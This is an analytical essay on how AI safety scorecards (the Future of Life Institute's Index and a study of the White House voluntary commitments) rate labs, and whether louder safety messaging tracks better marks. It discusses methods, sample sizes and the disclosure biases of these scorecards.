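Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* raises an obvious objection to the Index. A panel of economists worried mainly about slow adoption would have asked different questions. The institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its experts share that view. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, was issuing dire warnings about AI at a UN conference on the same day that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, accused the companies of "sprinting toward a cliff".

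Two of the ten information-sharing indicators in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition look particularly self-serving. Companies get credit for returning the institute's own questionnaire and for endorsing its October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely and controllably. If the experts weighted all ten indicators equally, these two would make up one-thirtieth of the overall score, or at most about 0.14 points. A difference of that size could reorder the companies near the bottom, but not the top three, which are at least 0.27 points apart.

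Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers can add whatever safeguards they need. This is a fair point about control over how people use a model, but a weaker excuse for publishing no safety framework, since an open developer can publish one as easily as a closed one can.

The institute can't verify what companies tell it. It says it has to assume their official reports are truthful, and that it often can't distinguish a company that does little about safety from one that discloses little. The Index therefore grades labs' statements partly on the basis of their other statements. Reporting by journalists and tests of the models only partly make up for this.

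### DeepSeek's silence

Aaronson and Moreno, whose October 2025 study supplied the earlier count of "safety" and "fair" in technical reports, compared what Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek said on their websites, in their technical documents and through their chatbots' answers to five standard questions about responsible AI. To count as responsible, a developer had to use at least one term from a list that included "trustworthy", "safe", "open" and "public good". The test measures vocabulary rather than conduct, since any company could pass by adding one of these terms to a web page.

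On their websites, Google discussed responsible AI broadly, while OpenAI focused mainly on safety. xAI wrote a little about safety, and DeepSeek did not discuss responsible AI on its US site. No company explained how its principles had shaped its chatbot or named the people who would be accountable for a failure.

The researchers then counted their keywords in technical reports from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. xAI had not yet published one. They found 391 uses in about 97,900 words and gave the share as .004%, but the correct figure is 0.4%. It is hard to say whether that is low, because technical reports are mostly about how a model works. The total also includes 53 uses of "open" and related words, 34 of them in DeepSeek's report, and a company that lets people download its models has other reasons to use that word.

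The chatbots made many more claims than the documents contained. All four claimed that their developers had filtered the training data to reduce bias. DeepSeek's claimed to uphold democratic ideals, including free speech, although the company had made no such promise in its report. Aaronson and Moreno think these answers reflect training priorities. But a chatbot describes its own training by predicting plausible text, and no executive has to stand behind what it says.

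The researchers' best comparison of words with conduct concerns privacy. All four chatbots said their training protected it, but xAI and OpenAI had reportedly let users' conversations become searchable on the web.

Anthropic brands itself as safe and xAI attacks other labs' safety rules, while DeepSeek stays silent. A silent company gives up any benefit of a safety reputation, but nobody can accuse it of hypocrisy. DeepSeek's main audience may also want something other than safety claims. Many developers choose its models because they are cheap, capable and free to download, and they can test the models themselves.

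In the signalling model, silence looks bad. If a good audit cost a careful lab only 2 and earned it 10, the lab would get one, so an audience should suspect a lab that doesn't. That inference is weaker for a Chinese company because, the institute notes, Chinese firms already face binding rules on matters such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents, which gives them less reason to make voluntary promises. DeepSeek has also been unusually open about some of its methods. In September 2025 its researchers published a peer-reviewed paper on how they had trained a reasoning model, which Aaronson and Moreno accept as a possible sign of commitment to openness and accountability. But openness about training doesn't show that a model is safe, and DeepSeek's technical report mentioned safety only once, in a chart.

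### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lets outsiders attack its models to find flaws, and answers them using only what each company had published by the end of 2024.

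OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. The average was 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. All 16 companies had signed the same promises, so the public could learn almost nothing about what a company would do from its signature alone.

The order of the top four means little. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so only three questions separate OpenAI from Microsoft. Two researchers scored each company independently and at first disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, about seven per company. The team settled these disagreements by discussion.

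The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. They did best on watermarking and similar ways of marking AI-generated pictures and sound, partly because companies without models that generate these passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

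A company could get a low score because it did nothing or because it published nothing, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish. A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed anything, because a company may have earned points for work it would have done anyway.

### Do louder labs get better marks?

The table below sets the labs' messages beside both sets of marks.

| Company | Safety message | White House score, end of 2024 | Index score, July 2026 |
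| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The danger is serious | 80.0% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | AI should benefit everyone and stay under control | 83.3% | 2.28 |
| Google | "Bold and responsible" | 76.7% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | "Humanist" | 73.3% | Not graded |
| xAI | "Truth-seeking", against "woke" rivals | Not scored | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Almost none | Not scored | 0.47 |
| SSI | "Safe" as a name | Not scored | Not graded |

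Only three companies have scores from both sources, and each source ranks a different one of them highest. Microsoft's score predates its "humanist" message by almost a year.

Companies that talk more about preventing catastrophe do seem to score higher on the Index. Someone who ranked the five graded companies by how much they talk about it might well put them in exactly the order of their scores. A random ranking would match that order only one time in 120, but that figure would mean something only if the person had ranked the companies before seeing the scores. The ranking is also debatable. Musk has warned about human extinction for years, and counting his warnings as xAI's would rank the company well above DeepSeek and perhaps above Google, which would break the pattern.

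Even if the link between safety messaging and good marks is real, the messaging may not be a sign of greater care. Both sets of marks reward disclosure, and a lab that talks a lot about safety usually also publishes a lot about it. The companies with the best marks are also rich and have very capable models, and capability can raise scores on safety tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety tests rose with general ability. The correlation with ability was 79% on one common test of how well a model's answers suit people's preferences. The Index uses different tests, but some of its marks for current harms may have a similar weakness.

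Following the same lab over time avoids some of these problems, because size and habits vary less within one lab over time than between labs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said they could support slowing or pausing frontier development if others did the same. Between December and July, the three companies' scores fell by 0.01, 0.03 and 0.07 respectively. Three companies over seven months is a small sample, but their scores did not rise as their warnings grew stronger.

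The scoring period also ends too early to cover the break-ins that the three highest-scoring labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclosed or confirmed between July and September 2026.
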